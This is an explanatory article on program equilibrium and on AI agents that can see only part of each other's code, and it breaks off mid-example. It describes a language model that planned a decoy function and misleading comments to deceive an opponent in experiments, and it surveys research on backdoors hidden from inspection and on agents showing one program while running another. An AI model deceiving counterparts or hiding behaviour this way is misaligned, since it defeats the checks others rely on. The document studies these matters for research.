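# Limited code visibility between AI agents: what changes when agents see only part of each other's programs

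## Games between programs that can read each other

Open-source game theory studies games in which the players act through computer programs, and each program can read the others before it acts. In ordinary game theory, players can't see how the others decide, and in some well-known situations this leaves everyone worse off than necessary. Programs that can read each other's code can avoid some of these bad outcomes. Under limited visibility, a program receives only part of the other's code, or some summary or test of it, and the question is how much of the benefit remains. The programs may be software agents working for different owners, but the same mathematics also models institutions, such as two companies that can read each other's bylaws.

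### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a numerical payoff for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can raise their own payoff by changing only their own action. It is the usual prediction of what rational players will do.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Defecting changes neither payoff. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

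| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. In the table, if the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and both players get 0 when they could have had 2 by both cooperating.

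Each player would like to offer to cooperate on the condition that the other does too, but the game doesn't allow conditional offers. A player can only cooperate or defect, and neither action influences what the other player chooses.

### Submitting a program instead of an action

In the program game, each player submits a program. A computer runs each program with the text of the other as its input, and each program outputs an action. The actions and payoffs are those of the base game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching to another program alone. The programs must be guaranteed to stop and give an answer, which the rules can ensure with a time limit or a restricted programming language.

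Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named the concept and gave it a general form. His example was a pair of programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. The idea was about twenty years old by then. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed it from the economist Ken Binmore's suggestion of studying players who wear a complete numerical encoding of their own program on their foreheads. As his paper was going to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. The economist Ariel Rubinstein took up the construction in the 1990s.

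All of them used essentially the same program, which now goes by the name CliqueBot:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Such a program has to compare the other program's text with its own, but it can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. Tennenholtz has the programming language supply each program with its own text. Howard showed that a program can make the comparison without this help. His program consists of a set of instructions and a quotation of those instructions. The quotation doesn't have to contain itself, because it covers only the instructions. The instructions check that the other program begins with the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. Only an identical program passes both checks.

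If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 0 if the new program defects or −1 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, even though they play the game only once.

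The argument for defecting is valid in the base game, where it compares two actions while holding the other player's action fixed. In the program game, a player who changes program also changes what the other program reads, and so may change what it does. A player can therefore no longer assume that the other will keep cooperating after a switch to defection.

Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of this program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With the payoffs above, each copy would earn 2 from each of the other four copies and 0 from each defector, for a total of 8. Each defector would earn 0.

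Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Against a program that always defects, no program can do better than 0. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every Nash equilibrium in which players choose definite actions in the base game is also a program equilibrium, with programs that simply play those actions.

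A worse problem is that CliqueBot cooperates with almost no other program. A copy with one extra space in a line of its code behaves the same way, but the two texts differ, so the original and the copy defect against each other. Howard saw this and remarked that populations divided by minute differences are "scarcely unknown in the real world". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which gave CliqueBot its name, compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

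One fix is for a program to carry a list of acceptable texts, but somebody has to draw up the list in advance. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the programs could differ everywhere else. More programs would then match, but a stray space inside the subroutine would still make the comparison fail. Comparing what the programs do instead of their text would avoid this problem, but van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, point out that this test is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike.

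### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

However, a program only needs to determine whether the other will cooperate with it, not whether the two are equivalent. It can do this by running the other program, but if each program begins by running the other, neither will finish unless something breaks the loop. It can instead search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate.

DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", comes from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). It searches every string of up to *k* characters for a formal proof that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Barasz and colleagues had earlier studied a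 version called FairBot, which has no limit on proof length.

If a program always cooperates, there is a short proof that it does, and DupocBot finds it if *k* is large enough. With a limit of ten characters, DupocBot would find no proof and defect. If a program always defects, no proof of its cooperation exists, provided that the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so DupocBot defects. Soundness also protects DupocBot from exploitation. It cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program cooperates, so it never receives the payoff of −1.

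When *k* is large, DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, because each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate. This result is hard to predict. Each program cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, so it looks as though neither search can succeed and both programs will run to the limit and defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations, around 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion in small groups.

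The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. The conditional then describes their code, since if there is a proof that both cooperate, each program's search will find it and each program will cooperate. The system can therefore prove the conditional, and so it can prove that both cooperate.

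This may seem like a trick, so here is the argument with the theorem spelled out. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building self-referential sentences like this.

1. Suppose that S has a proof. A proof can be checked, so the fact that S has one is itself provable. Combining that fact with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
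2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both searches find it and both programs do cooperate. This comes straight from the code.
3. Together, the first two steps establish that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is S. The reasoning so far is therefore a proof of S.
4. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The infinite regress does not arise because the argument never follows one program's search into the other's search and back again. It relies only on what the programs would do if they found a proof. However, DupocBot stops searching after *k* characters, while Löb's theorem places no limit on proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which gives mutual cooperation for every *k* above some threshold. Duclaux and colleagues have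 since checked the result in Lean, a language for writing machine-verified proofs.

The outcome depends heavily on whether a program looks for a proof of cooperation or of defection. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. By the same theorem, two CupodBots each find such a proof and defect, even though their rule gives opponents the benefit of the doubt. Duclaux and colleagues proved for their proof system that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for payoffs of 3 and −1.

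Two DupocBots with a large enough *k* also form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2 and could get more only by defecting while the other cooperates, which soundness rules out. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot is unaffected by extra spaces and comments. Critch showed that it cooperates with the broad class of programs that cooperate in response to a sufficiently short proof of cooperation, even if the two programs are written in different programming languages.

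DupocBot's tolerance still depends on proving, within its limit on proof length, that the other program will cooperate, so it may defect against a cooperative program whose code is tangled. Searching through every possible string also takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that a practical program would search more efficiently or try a known proof first, but in 2022 they listed getting two DupocBots to cooperate on an ordinary computer as an open problem.

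### Which outcomes are possible

Mutual cooperation is one of the outcomes that full visibility can support. Tennenholtz characterised all of them, for any number of players and any finite base game. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least the payoff that player could secure if all the others tried to minimise it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this payoff is 0, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too. Tennenholtz proved that every individually rational outcome of the base game is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

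His proof extends CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which lists each player's part in the desired outcome and a punishment for each player who might deviate. If all the submitted texts match, the program plays its own player's part. If one player's text differs, the others' programs play the actions that hold that player's payoff down. A player who switches programs alone can then get no more than the secure payoff, which is no better than their payoff in the desired outcome.

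The parts may involve chance, and the results can be lopsided. Suppose the agreed outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma is that the first player always cooperates while the second cooperates with probability one half. On average the first player gets 0.5 (half of 3, minus the 1 it gives up by cooperating) and the second gets 2.5. Most people would call this unfair, but it is a program equilibrium, because if the first player submitted a different program to seek better terms, the second player's program would always defect and the first player would get at most 0. An outcome that gives one player −1 cannot be an equilibrium, since that player could switch to a program that always defects and be sure of at least 0.

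Results of this type are known as folk theorems. The older ones concern games that the same players repeat indefinitely, so a player who defects today can be punished tomorrow. The program game has only one round, but a deviation can be punished within that round because the code reveals it before anyone acts. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach. It permits mutual cooperation, mutual defection and many unequal bargains in between, and the players must settle on the same one. In Tennenholtz's construction, their programs must also match character for character, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore call these equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

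Each of these equilibria also depends on what the programs receive as input. CliqueBot and Tennenholtz's punishing program check every character of the other program's text. DupocBot can ignore layout and comments, but it still needs all the code that affects the other program's choice, and the code it reads must be the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues use the term "full transparency" for the condition that each program receives the other's exact and complete code. They consider it a strong assumption, since the owner of an AI model may let others query the model without showing them its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

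## Why an agent rarely sees the whole program

Even if an owner shared an agent's weights, the agent would still be far from fully transparent to another agent. The other agent might be too small to process the weights, unable to check that they are the ones in use, or unable to predict the first agent's behavior even after reading them all. These obstacles are separate from lack of access and from each other, so removing one doesn't remove the others.

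### Access

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets an agent built by one company delegate work to an agent built by another. Google published it in April 2025, version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations now support it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) warns developers that they will not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

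Other agents get an agent card, a short file that each agent publishes at a fixed web address. The card must give the agent's name, a description, a version number, the addresses where other agents can reach it, some technical capabilities, the types of input and output it handles, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description and some tags, and may include example prompts. The card may also name the provider, link to documentation and carry a digital signature. It has no field for source code, the underlying model or the instructions from the agent's owner. Owners can add information through extensions, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

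A card that lists an agent's skills is enough to find one that can plan a route or suggest a recipe. It is little use in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it doesn't show how the agent treats a counterpart whose interests differ from its owner's. If DupocBot received a card in place of code, it would have no program to prove anything about, so it would defect against every agent, including a copy of itself. CliqueBot could compare two cards, but agents with identical cards may run different programs.

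Some agents know even less about each other. Duclaux and colleagues mention the case where two agents know only that they come from the same company or model family.

Developers choose how much of an agent to reveal. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists opacity among the protocol's benefits because it helps owners protect private data and intellectual property. Other developers publish their models' weights, as with DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, but a company that builds an agent on such a model can still keep its prompts and tools private.

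### Size

CliqueBot can read a program of any length because it compares two texts one character at a time. Neural networks have more trouble reading each other. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) that when two networks read each other, at least one must take in a network with at least as many parameters as its own. Most successful networks, however, are orders of magnitude larger than their inputs. As of 2023, the researchers knew of no project that had successfully trained general-purpose networks to play under full transparency.

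Two neural networks of the simplest kind, in which every input number connects to every first-layer unit with its own weight, cannot each take all of the other's parameters as input. If the first layer has 100 units, a network needs at least 100 times as many parameters as the network it reads. Two networks that read each other would therefore each have to be at least 100 times larger than the other.

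Language models avoid this contradiction because they apply the same weights to every piece of a text, however long the text is. But even a fairly small model like Qwen 2.5 7B would still have to read about 7 billion numbers, its parameters, to read a copy of itself, and training on ordinary text gives it little practice at interpreting them.

Each model can avoid the problem by writing a short program that plays for it, so the other side has only a page or two of code to read. Language models did this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). But the short program has to make the decisions on its own, which suits a Prisoner's Dilemma better than a contract negotiation.

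### Identity

In Tennenholtz's program game, a computer runs the same program texts that it shows to the other side. Agents on two companies' servers have no shared computer to ensure this. Suppose one player displays CliqueBot's text but runs a program that always defects. The other player's CliqueBot sees that the texts match and cooperates, so the cheater gets 3 instead of 2 and the other player gets −1. If players can do this, two CliqueBots are no longer an equilibrium. DupocBot is no safer, because its proof is about the displayed program, which may not be the one running.

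A2A cards offer little protection here. The provider writes the version number itself. Version 1.0 of the protocol added signed cards, which the Agentic AI Foundation, the body that now houses A2A, describes as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". But the provider computes the signature from the card, so a valid signature only helps show who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The provider could replace the model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools, and the signature would remain valid as long as the card stayed the same. Ruling this out would take attestation, which is evidence, usually from hardware or cryptography, that a stated program is the one running.

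An inspection can also go out of date without any dishonesty. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, two language models played ten rounds against each other and wrote a new program for each round. Before writing, each model saw its opponent's program from the previous round, which the opponent was about to replace. The programs could also check the opponent's current code when they ran, but they did this most in the first round, when the models had no earlier program to study, and much less afterwards. From the second round on, a model acting as judge classified only 9.9% of the strategic responses as independent of the opponent's previous program, so the models were mostly responding to code that might no longer be in use.

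### Understanding

Comparing what programs do is undecidable in general, but a competent reader may still do well with the programs people write. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public research library. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, averaging 76. A language model had to predict from the code alone whether each program would cooperate in every one of ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

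They also repeated the test on two altered versions of the code, both of which run the same way as the original. In the masked version, they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often reveal the strategy. In the obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of variables and functions with meaningless strings.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
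| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason before they answer as a matter of course. The figures for the other three come from runs in which the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, which helped a great deal. Mistral Small, another model in the test, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code.

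The better models lost little accuracy when the names disappeared, so they were clearly following the logic of the code. But o4-mini was still wrong about roughly one in eight original programs and one in six obfuscated ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

Better models won't remove all the errors, because some programs make random choices. The models were significantly less accurate on these programs, which make up 85 of the 239. A program that defects with probability 5% in each round has about a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting, so a reader who understands it perfectly and predicts cooperation throughout will still be wrong about 40% of the time.

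The test was also easier than a program game. The opponent always cooperated, so the models never had to work out how a program would respond to another program that was reading it. The strategies also came from a research library, whose contributors had no reason to write misleading code.

### Programs written to mislead

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games between models, the model writing a program did sometimes have a reason to mislead. Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both players under one of three instructions: maximise its score, maximise its score as cooperatively as possible, or deceive the opponent where that would help. The games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gains a point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points.

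Only the deceptive agents used feints often, and they did not score much higher than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost some points to the other types, but not many. The researchers then simulated a population in which higher-scoring types became more common. The plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while the cooperative and deceptive types could both persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

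One deceptive agent left a full record of its plan. It intended to look one move ahead, predict where its opponent would go and choose the best reply. To hide this, it proposed a decoy function resembling a simple rule for chasing the nearest coin, along with comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program contains neither the decoy nor the comments, probably in part because the prompt for writing the code prohibited comments. The loop that tries each move and predicts the opponent's response is not hidden, so a careful reader would find it.

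In a further experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with opponents whose code resembled their own. The two sides wrote their programs separately, and the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These results are encouraging but don't establish that reading code produced the cooperation. The prompt suggested Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, as a fallback, and two programs using it would also keep cooperating once they had started.

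Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list the assumption of "perfect transparency" among the limitations of their work, because agents outside an experiment may have less information. Their setup almost entirely removed the first three obstacles, because the programs were short and available in full, and each program received the same code that ran against it.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A developer who controls how a network is trained can hide behaviour much better than Kimi K2 did. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering its input. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps the key and tells paying applicants how to change the last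 few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan. The bank finds nothing wrong when it tests the model on ordinary applications.

Their most general construction works on any model. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. The developer adds a component that checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, the component changes the output. Otherwise, the model behaves as it did before. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing will find an input that triggers the change. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the extra component, so the guarantee holds only against inspectors with black-box access, who can test the model but not look inside it.

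Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple types of network, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor from an inspector who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers drawn at the start of training. The developer follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data, but draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that depends on the key. To detect the backdoor in any reasonable time, the inspector would have to tell the two distributions apart, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

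This is a problem for agents that demand proof, as DupocBot does. If an efficient search could find proofs that honest networks of this type have no such trigger, it would tell them apart from backdoored networks. It would never find a proof for a backdoored network, because the statement would be false. The theorem rules out such a search, so an agent that insisted on this proof would refuse to cooperate with honest networks too. The theorem is about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but an agent that chooses between cooperating and defecting does much the same thing.

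The networks in those proofs have a single hidden layer and are far simpler than today's models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a further weakness in one of the two constructions, where someone without the key can manipulate the network more effectively than someone with it. The paper gives a stronger result for a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. The developer generates the matrix in a way that lets them know one particular change they can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. The network then treats very different inputs as nearly identical. Networks built without a backdoor in this class have such weaknesses too, but nobody can find them in reasonable time. The two kinds of network are so alike statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could not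 reliably tell them apart.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, moved closer to practice by testing image classifiers of standard designs. On one common image dataset, their backdoor worked at least 93% of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Across all their tests, three existing detection methods did only slightly better than guessing. Their proof compares the backdoored network with an honest one that has random noise added to its weights, so it assumes that an inspector won't reject a model just for having noisy weights.

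The evidence for language models is more theoretical. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, showed that a developer can backdoor any model whose training procedure ends with an obfuscation step. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the required form of obfuscation is far from practical, and that honest developers would also have to obfuscate their models.

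Attackers often plant backdoors in language models by slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the rule for the trigger enters training only through such labels, it cannot stay secret from a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender can learn the rule by repeating the training that taught it to the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

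This helps a company that worries about outsiders tampering with its data, but it does much less for an agent facing another company's model. The other company can edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers, and Kaneko's proof covers neither method. The agent would also need examples of inputs that set off the trigger, which the other company has every reason to withhold.

### If everyone published everything

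If all owners published their agents' weights, prompts, tools and training data, access would no longer be an obstacle, but size and understanding still could be, depending on what the players chose to submit. Large networks would still be too big for each other to read and hard to predict, whereas an 80-line program is easy to read and usually possible to predict. Players who wanted others to trust them could submit a short program, if they were willing to give up what only a large network can do.

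Publishing a program would not reveal deliberately hidden behaviour, at least in the types of network that the proofs cover. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training, or several parties could generate them together, and the developer could then prove that it carried out the training correctly. They note that this works only when the developer is renting out computing power to run a standard procedure, and that the problem is considerably harder when the developer also contributes expertise. Publication would not solve the problem of identity either, since a company can publish one program and run another.

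## What the visible part must reveal for cooperation to be possible

An agent card, a company name and a set of test results each give an agent some idea of which program it is facing, though they are very different kinds of evidence. Duclaux and colleagues build a general model of limited visibility on this common feature. In their version of the program game, a program receives a belief instead of the other program's text. The belief is a list of programs that the other player might have submitted, with a probability for each.

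### Beliefs instead of code

The players choose from the same finite set of programs, and both know what is in it. For each action in the base game, the set includes a program that always plays that action. As before, every program must stop and output an action.

A transparency map determines the belief. It takes the program that the other player submitted and returns a probability for every program in the set. Each player has their own map, τ₁ for the first and τ₂ for the second, so one may see more than the other. If the players submit programs *p* and *q*, the first player's program runs on the belief τ₁(*q*) and the second player's runs on τ₂(*p*). The rest of the program game, including the definition of equilibrium, stays the same.

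Suppose two companies each offer one program that always cooperates and one that always defects, and an agent can see only which company made its counterpart. A natural map from programs to beliefs would return the same belief for both of a company's programs, with probability one half on each. A player who switches from one of these programs to the other changes their own action, but the other side sees no difference.

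With full visibility, the map puts probability 1 on the program the other player submitted, which gives Tennenholtz's program game. With no visibility, the map returns the same belief whatever the other player submits. Each program then has only one possible input, so it can play only one action, and choosing a program is equivalent to choosing an action in the base game.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma whether the programs see all, part or none of each other's code. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that, under any map, two programs that each always play one action are an equilibrium if and only if those actions are a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

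The model doesn't require the beliefs to be accurate. A map could assign near certainty to a cooperative program when the other player has submitted one that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues treat the map as a choice made by the designer of the agents' environment, since the designer controls what the agents can find out about each other.

### Acting on a belief

DupocBot needs a program as its input, so it can't run on a belief. Duclaux and colleagues convert it, and other ordinary programs, with a threshold vote. The converted program works out what the original would do against each candidate in its belief, then adds up the probabilities of the candidates with which the original would cooperate. If the total is at least α, a caution parameter between 0 and 1, the converted program cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

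For example, a converted DupocBot might be given a belief that assigns probability 0.7 to a program that always cooperates and 0.3 to one that always defects. It finds a proof of cooperation only for the first, so the total probability of the candidates with a proof is 0.7. It cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8. If α were 1, it would need a proof for every candidate, and if α were 0, it would cooperate with everyone.

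The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs give some idea of how cautious a program should be. If its counterpart cooperates with probability *r*, a cooperating program gets 3*r* − 1 on average, which is more than the 0 from mutual defection whenever *r* is above one third. However, a program that defects against the same counterpart gets 3*r*, so confidence that the counterpart will cooperate is never enough to make cooperation the better choice. Cooperation is better only if switching to a defecting program would change what the other program observes.

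The converted DupocBot loses the original's protection against exploitation. With α below 1, it may cooperate even when it believes there is a real chance that its opponent is a defector. Even with α at 1, a misleading map can leave the actual opponent off the list, so that the proofs are all about other programs.

A further gap can open even if the actual opponent is on the list. The converted DupocBot looks for a proof that the candidate would cooperate if it were certain of facing the converted DupocBot, but in the game itself the candidate may be much less certain. Suppose two converted DupocBots play each other, one with α at 0.5 and the other with α at 0.9. Each is given a belief that puts probability 0.8 on its actual opponent and 0.2 on a program that always defects. If each were certain of the other, both would cooperate, provided that their limit on proof length is large enough.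 Each therefore arrives at a total of 0.8, so the program with α at 0.5 cooperates and the one with α at 0.9 defects. Their payoffs are −1 and 3 respectively, although neither concealed anything or set out to exploit the other.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

If the map in that example always puts 0.8 on the actual opponent and 0.2 on the program that always defects, every program produces a different belief. A player who knows the map could then write a program that identifies its opponent exactly, even though the belief itself is uncertain. The players' incentives therefore depend less on the probabilities than on which programs produce the same belief.

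Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if the player can always obtain any action they like without changing what the other side observes. In full, take any program that the player might submit, any belief that it might receive, and any action. The set must then contain a program that

1. produces the same belief in the opponent as the program it replaces, and
2. plays the chosen action when it receives the belief in question.

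In the example of the two companies, both players have undetectable deviations because each company offers a program for each action. Under full visibility, neither player has any, because every change to a program is visible. Agents that see only each other's cards are close to the two-company case, because an agent can change while its card stays the same. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player judged only by test results is in a similar position on every input the tests leave out.

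Some programs use only part of the code available to them. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which many entrants' programs had access to the other program's full code but only checked whether it contained a particular string that meant "I will cooperate with you". An opponent could include the string and defect anyway. Filan admits that the rule doesn't quite make sense, but he thinks simple text checks were better than nothing for entrants who had to keep their programs short and fast.

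The main theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game produce exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. "Pure" means that players don't choose at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection.

The proof starts from any pure equilibrium of the program game, in which the first player plays *a* and the second plays *b*. Let *x* be a best reply to *b* for the first player in the base game. Since the first player has undetectable deviations, some program plays *x* in this situation and looks the same to the second player's program as the first player's equilibrium program. If the first player switched to it, the second player's program would receive the same belief as before and still play *b*, so the first player would get the payoff for *x* against *b*. No switch can raise a player's payoff in an equilibrium,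 so *a* must also be a best reply to *b*.

By the same reasoning, *b* is a best reply to *a*, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, the players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that always play its actions.

Each half of the proof uses only one player's undetectable deviations. If only one player can deviate undetectably, that player must still be playing a best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means defecting, and the other player will then defect too. Mutual cooperation is therefore impossible if even one player's program can change unseen, however much the other player reveals.

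In other games, visibility on one side can be enough. Suppose a seller chooses high or low quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. A sale at high quality is worth 1 to each of them. A sale at low quality is worth 2 to the seller and −1 to the buyer, and both get 0 if there is no sale. Without visibility, the seller would supply low quality to any buyer, so the buyer doesn't buy. If the seller's program is visible, the buyer can submit a program that buys only if the seller's program supplies high quality. Both then get 1, and neither gains by switching. The buyer's program can stay hidden because buying is the best reply to high quality, so the buyer has no reason to deviate. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld mentions the familiar case of an auctioneer who announces the algorithm that will decide who wins.

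Economists studied a similar problem long before anyone applied it to partly visible programs. A company might give its manager a contract that rewards a fierce response to price cuts, to deter a rival from cutting prices. But if the rival can't see the contract, the company could secretly write a milder one. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that unobservable contracts can't work as commitments, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes, if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary incentive problems between employer and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

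Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. Terms that an employer adopts only to motivate an agent or share risk may then also commit the agent. Something similar could happen with programs, because the theorem assumes that players can replace their hidden code without any loss. With the payoffs used here, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. If replacing the hidden code would lower the player's payoff by more than 1, the player has no reason to do it, even if nobody would notice. This may be true of an owner whose agent runs on a model that also serves thousands of other customers.

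### Random choices and the value of more visibility

The theorem doesn't cover equilibria in which players choose their programs at random. In the proof, the replacement program needs to play the right action for only one belief. Against a player who chooses at random, a program may receive several beliefs, and a replacement that does better on one may do worse on another.

An artificial example shows that this can make a difference. Every program has a red, blue or white label, which is all the other side sees. There are two white programs, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each red or blue program cooperates with either red or blue and defects against the other, and the set includes versions that cooperate with white and versions that don't. Both players have undetectable deviations, because for any label and any one belief, the set has a program with that label that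 cooperates and one that defects.

Now suppose each player tosses a coin to choose between a red program that cooperates only with red and a blue program that cooperates only with blue. Half the time the colours match and both programs cooperate. Otherwise both defect, so the average payoff is 1. A player who switches to a red program that cooperates only with blue gets 3 against red and −1 against blue, which also averages 1. A blue program that cooperates only with red does equally well, and a white program gets at most 0. No switch raises a player's average payoff, so this is an equilibrium with cooperation half the time.

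This equilibrium exists only because no red or blue program defects against both colours. A red program that did would average 1.5, so its owner would switch to it. In practice, an owner who can hide any change can usually hide a program that always defects. If every program has a double that looks the same but always defects, no equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma includes any cooperation, random or otherwise, because a player who switched to the double would gain 1 every time the original program would have cooperated.

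Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more visibility always enlarges the set of possible outcomes. It helps programs detect defection, but it also changes their inputs, which may change their responses. For instance, a program might cooperate only when its belief is evenly split between two particular opponents. It would then defect if a more revealing map identified which of the two it faced. A program that ignored the extra information would avoid this problem, but the set of available programs may not contain one. In the researchers' numerical experiments, cooperation generally rose with visibility.

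Work on repeated games in which players see imperfect signals of what the others did in earlier rounds gives reasons to expect either answer. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that better signals enlarge the set of payoffs that pure strategies can sustain in equilibrium. One signal is better than another, in this sense, if adding noise to the first could produce the second. But Kandori and Obara (2003), in *Less is More*, described a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the set of equilibrium payoffs grows as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' hidden actions. In the limit, the players lose nothing compared with full cooperation. Kandori's theorem allows such cases because it applies only to pure strategies and to one sense of "better". Neither result is about programs that read each other, so the question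 remains open for program games.

### A program with a visible part and a hidden part

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds, each managed by an AI system and each with 10,000 dollars left to give. Both funds value a dollar spent on fighting climate change at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units, and neither cares about the other town's streets. In thousands of units, with the first fund's payoff first, the results are:

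| | Second fund gives to climate | Second fund gives to its town |
|---|---|---|
| **First fund gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **First fund gives to its town** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

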